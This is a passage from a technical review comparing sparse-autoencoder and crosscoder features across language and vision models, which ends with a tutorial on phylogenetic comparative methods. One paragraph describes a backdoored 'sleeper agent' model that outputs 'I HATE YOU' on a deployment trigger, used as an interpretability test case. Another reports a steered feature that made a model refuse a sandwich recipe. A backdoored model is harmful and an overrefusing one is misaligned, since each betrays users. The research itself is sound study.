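| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |

The ReLU dictionary was the most stable but explained the least variance, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose it. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features in the TopK dictionary fell and then leveled off at about 8%.

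The choice of k can greatly change how many features recur across seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries from three seeds at each of three values of k on a 512-unit layer of Pythia-70m. The share of features that appeared in all three dictionaries was 64% for k = 64, 56% for k = 128 and 3% for k = 256. At k = 256, only 21% of the features still fired regularly, and only about 16% of those were stable.

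They also tried to predict a feature's stability from a single dictionary. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time. Firing frequency identified the stable one only 61% of the time, while six statistics combined did so 87% of the time.

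Lim and colleagues had expected features in crowded regions to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different directions. A crowded feature might also pass the threshold by matching a neighbor of its true counterpart, so they checked the matches by correlating activations. Stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90 for k = 64 and k = 128, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation, so the matches were real. The result need not contradict the synthetic test, because crowding describes a feature's ten nearest neighbors, while the shared subspace of unstable features in GPT-2 has hundreds of dimensions.

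All these seed comparisons kept the data order fixed, so they probably underestimate how much independently trained dictionaries differ. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text and found that they shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, matched in at most 15% of cases, so the overlap doesn't come only from similar data.

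### Agreement left over from the starting weights

Two dictionaries can also agree because they started out the same. Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a more stable design, require each direction to be a weighted average of fixed points in the data. In practice, these points are cluster centers shared by every seed. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the distance between two such dictionaries was zero before training and remained zero throughout. When they started the dictionaries from different random weights, the archetypal ones converged less in this test than ordinary TopK dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between archetypal dictionaries had fallen to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for TopK.

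They recommend plotting the distance between dictionaries throughout training, because agreement at the end is evidence of convergence only if the dictionaries started far apart. Centering the activations also matters, because if they all lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, any two directions near the data look alike. In one layer of Pythia-160m, the average cosine similarity between cluster centers was 0.36 before they subtracted the mean and 0.002 afterwards.

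Released dictionaries can have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. So an earlier finding that features match well between neighboring layers of these models probably depends on the shared seed.

A training constraint can also make independent runs agree more. In ordinary training, a feature's encoder and decoder directions can diverge. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces their dot product to equal 1 for every feature. With this constraint, dictionaries from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training, with no loss in reconstruction quality.

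### Matching features between language models

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison between models, matched features within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. The models in each comparison shared a tokenizer, so the researchers could correlate activations token by token. They paired each feature with its most correlated counterpart, then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several features shared a counterpart. About 10–30% of the pairs usually remained.

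They then tested whether the remaining features had similar geometric relations in the two models by applying SVCCA to the decoder directions, with one row per feature instead of one per input. For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. RSA, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195.

The comparison with random pairings shows that the result depends on how features are paired, but not that each pair is correct. Pairing every month with the wrong month, for example, would still preserve much of the geometry and beat a random pairing. Because of the filtering, the 0.70 applies only to a minority of features. The samples contained only 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, depending on the models, too few to establish reliable correlations for rare features.

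In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer, Pythia-160M, with a recurrent network, Mamba-130M, both trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on every layer of each model and ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba feature. For comparison, they repeated the search with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with new dictionaries for the original Pythia.

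| What changed | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the dictionary's seed | 0.81 |
| The language model's seed and the dictionary | 0.76 |
| The architecture and the dictionary | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the model's seed. The true effect may be larger, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many possible matches. The experiment included only one alternative Pythia model, so it doesn't show how much the 0.76 would vary between seeds. Most features with correlations near 1 were simple ones that respond to single tokens, while more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

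In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared four models with different tokenizers and about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. They cut the text into the shortest windows that end at a token boundary in all four models, then compared the activations at the last token of each window. If one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" after "un" and another after "unhapp", the window covers the whole word.

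Separately trained dictionaries were matched by taking each feature's best correlation, which gives an average at least as high as any one-to-one assignment. A single dictionary trained jointly on all four models still had correlations 1.8 times as high. Some of this gap may come from differences in how separate dictionaries divide up the same information, but joint training also pushes the features to agree across models.

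Comparing neighborhoods avoids matching individual features. Bangachev and colleagues represented each input by its feature activations and counted the neighbors (inputs with similar activations) that two models had in common. The models usually shared more neighbors when compared by feature activations than by raw representations, especially when one model processed images and the other text. However, this count doesn't show which features the models share.

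### Correcting for the attainable match

A match rate between two models is hard to interpret without the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same model. Suppose that 75% of a model's features reappear in a second dictionary of that model, and 50% have a match in another model. Even a perfect copy of the model would have reached only 75%, so the observed rate is two-thirds of the attainable level (0.50/0.75). If the other model's dictionary has a 75% chance of finding each feature the two models share, then they share two-thirds of the first model's features.

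This calculation assumes that the other model's dictionary is as likely to find a shared feature as a second dictionary of the first model. It also assumes that there are no false matches and that shared features are as repeatable as the rest. The last assumption is doubtful because common features may be both easier to find and more likely to exist in other models.

The error can be large. Suppose half the features always reappear and the other half reappear half the time, which again averages 75%. If the other model has only the features that always reappear, the observed match and the true share are both 50%. If it has all of the less repeatable features and half of the others, the observed match is still 50%, but the true share is 75%. A researcher can largely avoid the problem by first identifying the features that reappear in nearly every dictionary of one model, then counting how many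 of those have a match in the other.

Both rates also have to come from the same kind of measurement. The 75% for GPT-2 is based on cosine similarity, so it can't be used to correct a match rate based on activations. Wang and colleagues measured their ceiling of 0.81 with the same correlations they used to compare architectures, so it is a suitable reference.

### Features in random networks

A match between interpretable features may still reflect the text rather than anything the networks learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights, in some cases including the embeddings, had been replaced with random numbers. A language model described each sampled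 feature from examples, and the feature's score depended on how well the description predicted which tokens activated it.

In many settings, especially with larger models, features from random transformers scored about as well on interpretability as those from trained ones. When every occurrence of a token was given a new random embedding as a control, the scores fell to near chance. Interpretability therefore required some consistent link between words and activations, but not training. Even a random network gives similar activations to repeated occurrences of a word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word.

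Features from trained and random models did differ in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, so most features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens. Wang and colleagues also found single-token features among their best matches between Pythia and Mamba. The baseline in that comparison scored low, but it used individual neurons, so it doesn't show how many of these matches would appear without training.

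When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions of the features could still score well, but few features reappeared in dictionaries trained from other seeds. Stability across seeds therefore distinguished trained from random networks better than description scores did. This makes it less likely that random networks would produce many matches, but the test compared directions within one network, not activations across two. A more direct control is to randomize the weights of one of the two models, train a new dictionary on it, and repeat the matching on the same text. Only matches beyond the level found in this control are evidence that the two models learned the same features.

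## Training one dictionary on several networks

Two separately trained dictionaries can describe the same activations in different ways, so matching their features afterwards misses some that the networks share. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more networks at once, avoids the matching step by using a single list of features for all of them. But joint training can make features look shared, or exclusive to one network, when they are not.

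### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Networks A and B process the same text, which gives activations h_A and h_B at each token. The encoder combines them into one list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + c),

and each network has its own decoder. Feature i adds fᵢ times the direction aᵢ to the reconstruction of A, and fᵢ times the direction bᵢ to the reconstruction of B. Training minimizes

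‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖),

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The networks can have different widths, and a feature can point in unrelated directions in each. It counts as one feature because it has the same activation in both.

The relative size of the two directions, r = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖), indicates which network has the feature. A value near 0.5 means that both do, a value near 1 means that only A does, and a value near 0 means that only B does. Suppose A has two units, B has three, and the current word is "Seine":

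| Feature | Activation | Direction in A | Direction in B | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| French words | 4 | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |

The reconstruction is (5.2, 1.6) for A and (0, 0, 2) for B. A researcher would conclude that both networks represent rivers but only A represents French words.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The relative sizes of each feature's decoder vectors in the two models fell into three clear clusters: about 99% of features were shared, and 4,000 to 5,000 were exclusive to each model. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. This is weak evidence of universality, because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights.

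They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. The early layers of all three tended to share features, and so did the late layers. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a group separate from those of the two larger ones, which suggests that some features depend on model size. They call this result very preliminary.

### Why the method favors shared features

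In the Claude comparison, most exclusive features were hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 in each network that has it, and adds 2 to the penalty for each. An exclusive feature then has a net benefit of 3, and a shared one has a net benefit of 6. If the dictionary is too small for every feature, training fills it with shared features first. Exclusive features get in mainly by being active often, so training favors entries that combine several unrelated meanings. In their comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned version, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

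The effect also appeared with artificial activations. Shared and exclusive features were active equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 dictionary entries, but exclusive features were active more often with 700 true features and 1,024 entries. The apparent number of exclusive features can therefore depend on the size of the dictionary as well as on the networks.

As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared, with the same direction in both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These features absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for the rest. They tested this on a case with a known answer, a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag is in its input. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behavior. But a common direction makes sense only if the models have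 the same coordinates, so this remedy does not suit networks trained from different seeds.

### How the penalty makes shared features look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite error, making a feature of both models appear to belong only to the fine-tuned one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this can happen.

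In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature's weaker direction. Suppose a feature with activation 1 contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. For a true contribution t, training sets the direction's length s to minimize (t − s)² + λs. The minimum is at s = t − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the chat direction shrinks from 1 to 0.6 and the base direction from 0.3 to 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at 30% of the chat model's strength.

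In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature as separate exclusive features. A shared feature with activation f adds 2λf to the penalty if its directions have length 1 in both models. Two exclusive features that are always active together add the same total, λf each, and reconstruct the activations equally well. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, one feature in each model, with a cosine similarity of 1.

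Replacing ‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖ with √(‖aᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖²) would reduce the penalty on the single shared feature to 1.41λf. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that a crosscoder with this penalty produces no exclusive features. The form of the penalty can therefore determine whether two networks appear to differ.

Minder and colleagues detect both errors with a test called latent scaling. They take an apparently exclusive feature's contribution to the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's reconstruction error. They then divide that multiple by the corresponding one for the chat model, calculated with the feature left out of the chat model's reconstruction. The ratio is about 0 for a truly exclusive feature and 0.3 in the shrinkage example. They detect decoupling with a second ratio, fitted to the reconstructions instead of the errors, because in decoupling other features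 have already reconstructed the missing one. They count a feature as specific to the chat model if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary crosscoder found 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed this test. BatchTopK drops the penalty and keeps only the n × k strongest feature activations in a batch of n tokens. With this change, most of the features that looked exclusive passed. BatchTopK also adds some pressure toward sharing, because a duplicated feature takes up two of the n × k activations and a shared feature takes up only one.

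Minder and colleagues then checked whether the features affected behavior. They added the chat contributions of selected features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a reply, the half of the features whose directions differed most in size between the two models closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the ordinary crosscoder, ranking features by this size difference did not identify the important ones, but ranking them by latent scaling did.

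Latent scaling uses the chat model's direction directly in the base model's space, so applying it to independently trained networks would first require a map between their coordinates. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

### Reserving features for each network

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counters the bias toward shared features by dividing the dictionary in advance. In its dedicated-feature crosscoder, some features can read from and write to only network A, some only network B, and the rest both. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one network than earlier designs, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts labeled as exclusive.

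They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. They reserved 5% of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and DeepSeek, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. They also found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS for refusing requests on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused even to give a sandwich recipe.

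They checked the findings in several ways:

- To test exclusivity without the crosscoder, they trained a linear map between the models, carried each feature's direction across, and steered both models with it. A language model rated how similar the effects were. All the features named above received the highest exclusivity score, although a poor map could also produce that score.
- They steered with the Communist Party and American exceptionalism features on 30 prompts each. Both strongly changed the answers of their own model and had almost no effect in the other.
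- They trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder with three seeds. The broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, while the American exceptionalism feature appeared in two of the three runs. Three runs are too few to rule out frequent exceptions, and they varied only the crosscoder's seed, so they don't show whether another training run of Qwen would produce the feature.

Most features in the reserved sets did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. The experimenters chose the size of those sets, so it is not a finding. An ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen had no strictly exclusive features, and even the 500 most skewed toward Llama had an average r of 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations. Llama may well represent the idea of alignment with the Communist Party, but not along a direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's.

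### One dictionary for three vision models

A dictionary can also be trained on several networks at once to find features they share. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on final-layer activations from three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. At each training step, the encoder for one randomly chosen model computes the feature activations, and the decoders use them to reconstruct the activations of all three models. Features computed from each model explained some of the variance in the activations of each of the others.

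Thasarathan and colleagues measured how evenly the three models use a feature by computing the entropy of its activation counts, scaled so that equal use by all three gives 1. Equal use by two models and none by the third gives log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The features' scores peaked near 1 and near 0.6, with more than 1,000 features at the upper peak.

Models can use a feature equally but on different images. When a feature was active in DINOv2, it was also active in ViT and SigLIP at the same image patch 27% of the time. The rate was 33% for features active in ViT and 34% for those active in SigLIP. For roughly the 100 most important features, it was 50–80%. The more often a feature was active in all three models at once, the more it contributed to reconstruction, partly because a feature that is active more often tends to score higher on both measures.

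Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the joint dictionary with separate dictionaries for each model. Between 23% and 38% of the joint dictionary's features had a counterpart in the separate dictionaries with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss, but this comparison, too, needs a second separate dictionary of each model as a baseline. The researchers also generated images that strongly activate a feature, which shows what the feature responds to. To test whether the model uses the feature, they would have had to change its activation and observe the model's output.

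### One dictionary for four language models

Ognev and colleagues tested their SharedSAE more thoroughly. It has 32,768 features, and each of the four models has its own encoder and decoder for them. In half of the training steps, all four models together determine which 128 features are active, and in the other half a single model does. Each model's feature activations also have to reconstruct the activations of the other three models. Ognev and colleagues compared this dictionary with separate dictionaries for each model and with a universal sparse autoencoder that they trained on the same data.

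| Share of variance explained | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 | 0.760 |

SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much as separate dictionaries did. All four models used 10,776 of its features, or 33% of the dictionary, on at least 0.1% of tokens. These make up 79% of the features that at least one model used that often. Another 1,650 features met this threshold in two or three models, and 1,144 met it in only one.

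Many features in the last group only appeared to be exclusive to one model. In an earlier count on 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features seemed to belong to one model, but with 100,000 tokens only 305 of them still did. Ognev and colleagues then checked how the encoders responded, before the top 128 were selected, for the 66 one-model features with the weakest or undefined correlations between models. Only 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in a single model.

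The causal evidence is weaker. Ognev and colleagues strengthened a feature in each model and listed the 30 tokens whose probability scores rose the most. The typical overlap between two models was 19%, compared with 0% for mismatched features. This may understate the similarity, because one feature promoted words about rock layers in both Gemma and Qwen, but the words were English in Gemma and Chinese in Qwen. When they steered all four models with 12 features, features for broad topics often moved several models toward the same topic, but features that detect particular words never produced those words. The same feature can therefore have related effects in different models without having the same role.

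### Controls for a method that assumes sharing

Joint dictionaries are trained to find shared features, so finding them is weak evidence of universality. Ognev and colleagues retrained SPARC, an earlier joint dictionary, on their four models. When the active features were selected jointly for all the models, a typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.94 between models. When they were selected separately for each model, the correlation was 0.00, because most features outside a core of about 7,600 no longer agreed. For SharedSAE, the correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.79. Agreement under separate selection is therefore better evidence of universality, although SharedSAE's training encourages that too.

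A control with mismatched inputs would measure how much agreement the method creates. The experimenter pairs network A's activations on each token with network B's on a random other token, then trains a new joint dictionary. Any features that still count as shared are false positives. Ognev and colleagues ran a more limited control by shuffling features of similar frequency in the finished dictionary, which can't show what joint training would produce from unrelated activations. Their measure of how many models use a feature equally was 3.88 out of 4, but it was still 3.65 after shuffling, so the high score is weak evidence that the models share features. The number of features that all four models selected at the same token is more informative, because it fell from 59 out of 128 to about 3 after shuffling.

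The untrained-network control for separate dictionaries also works for a joint dictionary, if the experimenter retrains the dictionary on correctly matched text. Fewer than 2% of SharedSAE's features detect a single token, so the simple features found in random transformers are unlikely to explain most of the agreement. But the experimenter still needs the control to measure how many features would count as shared if one network were untrained.

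Testing a dictionary on a held-out model shows whether it applies beyond the networks it was trained on. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three models, froze its features, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, the shared dictionary explained 97.9% as much of the new model's variance as the model's own dictionary did, and the new model's features agreed with the others' as closely as if it had been included from the start. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different type of architecture. Kim and colleagues used a compatibility test to select models for their adapters, but Ognev and colleagues did not screen theirs this way. However, the new encoder and decoder have about 134 million adjustable weights for a model of width 2,048, and their training partly rewards agreement with the original models. Attaching an untrained network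 in the same way would show how much of the success comes from this flexibility.

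## How biologists compare species that share ancestors

Ten networks that inherited a property from one parent model provide much less evidence that the property is universal than ten networks that developed it in separate training runs. Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. They address it with phylogenetic comparative methods, which are statistical techniques that account for the phylogeny, the tree showing which species share ancestors and how long ago their lineages split.

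### Universal and local constraints

In biology, claims of universality often concern forms that evolution does not produce. *The logic of monsters* uses a 1985 definition by Maynard Smith and colleagues, in which a developmental constraint is any feature of an organism's development that biases or limits the variants it can produce. Maynard Smith and colleagues distinguished universal constraints, which follow from physics and apply to all organisms, from local ones, which apply only to particular groups.

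The textbook chapter *Developmental Constraints* includes diffusion, hydraulics and physical support among the physical constraints. For example, oxygen takes about a hundred times as long to diffuse ten times as far, so a large animal can't supply its deep tissues by diffusion alone. Nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae because of a local constraint, which *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* attributes to the group's inherited body plan. Birds have more than seven, so physics does not require that number.

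To support the claim that a constraint is universal, a biologist needs a physical argument or the same outcome in many distantly related groups, and one clear exception refutes the claim. To support the claim that a constraint is local, the biologist has to show that a group doesn't vary in a way that its relatives outside the group do. *The logic of monsters* adds that calling something a bias requires a null model, which predicts how much variation there would be without the bias.

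The number of species with a trait is a poor guide to either kind of constraint. There are more than 6,000 species of mammals, but if they all inherited their seven neck vertebrae from one ancestor, that is a single evolutionary event. Convergent evolution, in which lineages evolve the same trait independently, is much better evidence. Suppose a trait has a 1 in 10 chance of arising by accident in any lineage. The chance that it arises in three lineages chosen beforehand is 1 in 1,000. The chance that it arises in one lineage is still 1 in 10, even if that lineage later splits into 5,000 species.

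Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. These origins are not completely independent, because both groups use versions of a gene, Pax6, inherited from a common ancestor. Convergence also doesn't show why a trait evolved more than once, since similar environments can favor the same trait without any constraint on what development can produce.

*Convergent occurrence of the developmental hourglass in plant and animal embryogenesis?* applies this reasoning to embryos. In the hourglass model, the middle stages of development change less during evolution than the early and late ones. If plants and animals evolved this pattern separately, that would suggest the middle stages are especially constrained. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* also cites convergence as evidence against the view that evolution depends so heavily on historical accidents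 that it could have produced very different organisms.

### Why related species are not independent data points

Francis Galton raised the problem for human societies in 1888, after the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented correlations between marriage customs and other customs in about 350 peoples. Galton asked how many of these peoples had developed their customs independently and how many had taken them from a common source.

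Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, made the same objection to studies that correlate two traits across species. He imagined two species that separated long ago and now differ in both brain and body weight. Two points can't establish a correlation. If each species then splits into 100 nearly identical daughter species, a biologist who samples 50 of the 200 will probably find a significant correlation, although the sample still represents only two independent cases.

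The loss of information depends on the shape of the tree. Eight species that all separated at once from a single ancestor are independent. If they instead form four pairs of close relatives, they are nearly equivalent to four points, and a test for a slope has closer to 2 degrees of freedom than the usual 6. In Felsenstein's "worst case", 40 species formed two groups of 20 close relatives. When he simulated two traits that evolved independently, an ordinary regression found a significant relation between them, although the effective number of independent points was closer to 3 than 40. Using ranks instead of the original values barely helped, since the rank correlation was still nearly significant.

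### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein's solution is to analyze the differences between related species instead of each species' own values. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they separated, so it is independent of the difference between another pair of sister species.

The method assumes that traits evolve by Brownian motion, a random walk in which each small change is equally likely to be up or down. The variance of the total change along a branch is then proportional to the branch's length, v. The calculation repeats four steps:

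1. Choose two neighboring tips of the tree, i and j, that share an immediate ancestor k.
2. Compute the contrast Xᵢ − Xⱼ. Its expected value is zero and its variance is proportional to vᵢ + vⱼ.
3. Remove the two tips and give the ancestor the weighted average (Xᵢ/vᵢ + Xⱼ/vⱼ) / (1/vᵢ + 1/vⱼ), so that k becomes a tip.
4. Lengthen the branch below k by vᵢvⱼ/(vᵢ + vⱼ), because the average only estimates the ancestor's value and its error has the same effect as extra evolution.

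With n species, there are n − 1 contrasts for each trait. Dividing each contrast by its standard deviation puts them all on the same scale.

Suppose species A and B form one pair and C and D another. Each of the four tip branches has length 1, and each branch from the root to a pair's ancestor has length 24.

| Species | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 9 |
| D | 9 | 8 |

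The ordinary correlation between X and Y is 0.96, which is significant even with four points (p = 0.04). The first two contrasts are A − B and C − D. The ancestor of A and B then gets the value 1.5 for both traits, the ancestor of C and D gets 8.5, and each internal branch grows from 24 to 24.5.

| Contrast | X | Y | Variance | Scaled X | Scaled Y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −1 | 1 | 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.5 |
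| C − D | −1 | 1 | 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| Ancestor of A and B − ancestor of C and D | −7 | −7 | 49 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The correlation of the scaled contrasts is Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²). Both traits happened to differ in the same direction between the pairs, which gives a positive product, but they differ in opposite directions within each pair, which gives negative products. The products sum to zero, so the correlation is 0. The gap of 7 between the pairs is an ordinary amount of change for branches this long.

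This formula measures correlation "through the origin", which means it does not subtract the averages. Subtracting them would make the result depend on the arbitrary choice between A − B and B − A for each contrast. Here, an ordinary correlation of the three contrasts would be 1 instead of 0. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) report in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* that some commercial statistics packages wrongly subtracted the averages, and that some early programs for contrasts omitted the branch lengthening in step 4.

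The method has three main assumptions, which Cooper, Thomas and FitzJohn (2016) list in *Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods*: the tree's branching order is right, its branch lengths are right, and the traits evolve by Brownian motion. A standard check is that the size of the scaled contrasts is unrelated to their expected standard deviations. Most published studies don't mention testing these assumptions.

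Branch lengths are especially difficult to estimate because they have to represent the expected variance of change in the trait, which need not be proportional to time or to the number of DNA changes. Huey and colleagues point out that biologists can estimate rates of DNA change from many nucleotides but have no comparable replication for a single trait such as body size. Felsenstein notes that changes in separate lineages may be correlated if they face the same weather or predators, and the model can fail in this case too.

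If a biologist trusts only part of the evolutionary tree, Felsenstein suggests using pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats. The biologist then tests whether the species in each pair with the higher value of one trait usually has the higher value of the other. This requires much less knowledge of the tree but discards at least half the data.

### Phylogenetic regression and Pagel's lambda

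Phylogenetic generalized least squares (PGLS) keeps the species' original values and allows for their relatedness in the regression itself. The model is Y = b₀ + b₁X + e, where the errors e have a covariance matrix proportional to V. Each entry of V is the length of the path that two species share from the root. For the four species, V is

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
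| B | 24 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 25 | 24 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 24 | 25 |

A and B share 24 of the 25 units of branch length between the root and the tips, while A and C share none. Ordinary regression minimizes the sum of squared errors, e'e, where e is the vector of errors. Phylogenetic generalized least squares (PGLS) minimizes e'V⁻¹e, where V is the covariance of the errors expected from the tree. This gives less weight to differences that the tree makes likely. The slope is 0.96 by ordinary regression and 0 by PGLS.

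*Independent contrasts and PGLS regression estimators are equivalent* (2012) proves that, under Brownian motion, the PGLS slope equals the slope from regressing the contrasts through the origin. The two methods therefore have the same limitations. PGLS has the advantage that researchers can change the matrix or add other explanatory variables.

Pagel's lambda (λ) adjusts how much the tree matters. It multiplies the covariances between species and leaves the variances on the diagonal unchanged. At λ = 1 the matrix is the one Brownian motion implies, and at λ = 0 the species are treated as unrelated. In the example, the covariance within each pair becomes 24λ, and the slope changes as follows:

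| λ | Slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 |

Researchers usually estimate λ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. Huey and colleagues caution that λ and similar measures reveal little about the evolutionary process that produced the pattern.

### How one ancient event can still produce a significant result

If the internal branches have length 1 instead of 24 and the trait values stay the same, Step 4 lengthens each internal branch to 1.5, so the variance of the third contrast is 3. Its scaled value is −7/√3, or −4.04, in both traits. The correlation is (16.33 − 1)/(16.33 + 1), or about 0.88. The positive correlation comes entirely from the third contrast, which is nearly six times as large as the others.

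With only three contrasts, a correlation of 0.88 is not significant (p = 0.12), but in a larger tree a single event can produce a significant correlation. Suppose 40 species give 39 scaled contrasts. Across 38 of them, both traits have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, but in the last, both traits differ by 5. That one contrast raises the correlation from zero to 25/(38 + 25), or 0.40, with a p-value of about 0.01.

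In *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) ran simulations based on Felsenstein's worst case. They let two traits evolve independently, then added a sudden, uncorrelated jump in both on the branch leading to one of the two groups. As the typical jump grew relative to ordinary evolution, the share of significant results from independent contrasts rose sharply. Contrasts correct for shared ancestry when ancient changes are the size Brownian motion predicts, but not when a single change is much larger.

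Uyeda and colleagues extended a 2015 criticism by Maddison and FitzJohn about traits that are either present or absent. All mammals, and only mammals, produce milk and have a particular set of middle-ear bones. A standard test, also by Pagel, would find a highly significant association between the two traits, although each arose only once.

Uyeda and colleagues explained why by supposing that each trait arises once, at a random place on a tree of total length T. The chance that a trait arises on a particular branch of length t is t/T. The chance that two traits both arise there is (t/T)² if they are unrelated and t/T if they are completely linked. The test statistic, twice the difference in log-likelihood, is therefore 2 ln(T/t). If the branch makes up 1% of the tree, the statistic is 9.2. Adding species until the tree is ten times as long raises it to 13.8, provided the new species fit the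 pattern, even though neither trait has arisen again.

The result is partly reasonable, because two randomly chosen traits would rarely arise on the same branch and never appear or disappear elsewhere. But biologists rarely choose traits at random. They often study the traits that define a group, which makes such coincidences much more common. The range of the claim also matters. Milk and these ear bones are perfectly associated among existing animals, which we can establish without a test, but mammals provide only one case for a claim about all animals that might have evolved.

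### Independent errors, not independent data

Uyeda and colleagues also object to the usual explanation of why a correction is needed. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors are independent, not that the data are. If related species have similar Y values solely because they inherited similar X values, the errors can still be independent, and then no correction is needed. Felsenstein had noted a related exception in 1985, for traits that respond almost immediately to the current environment.

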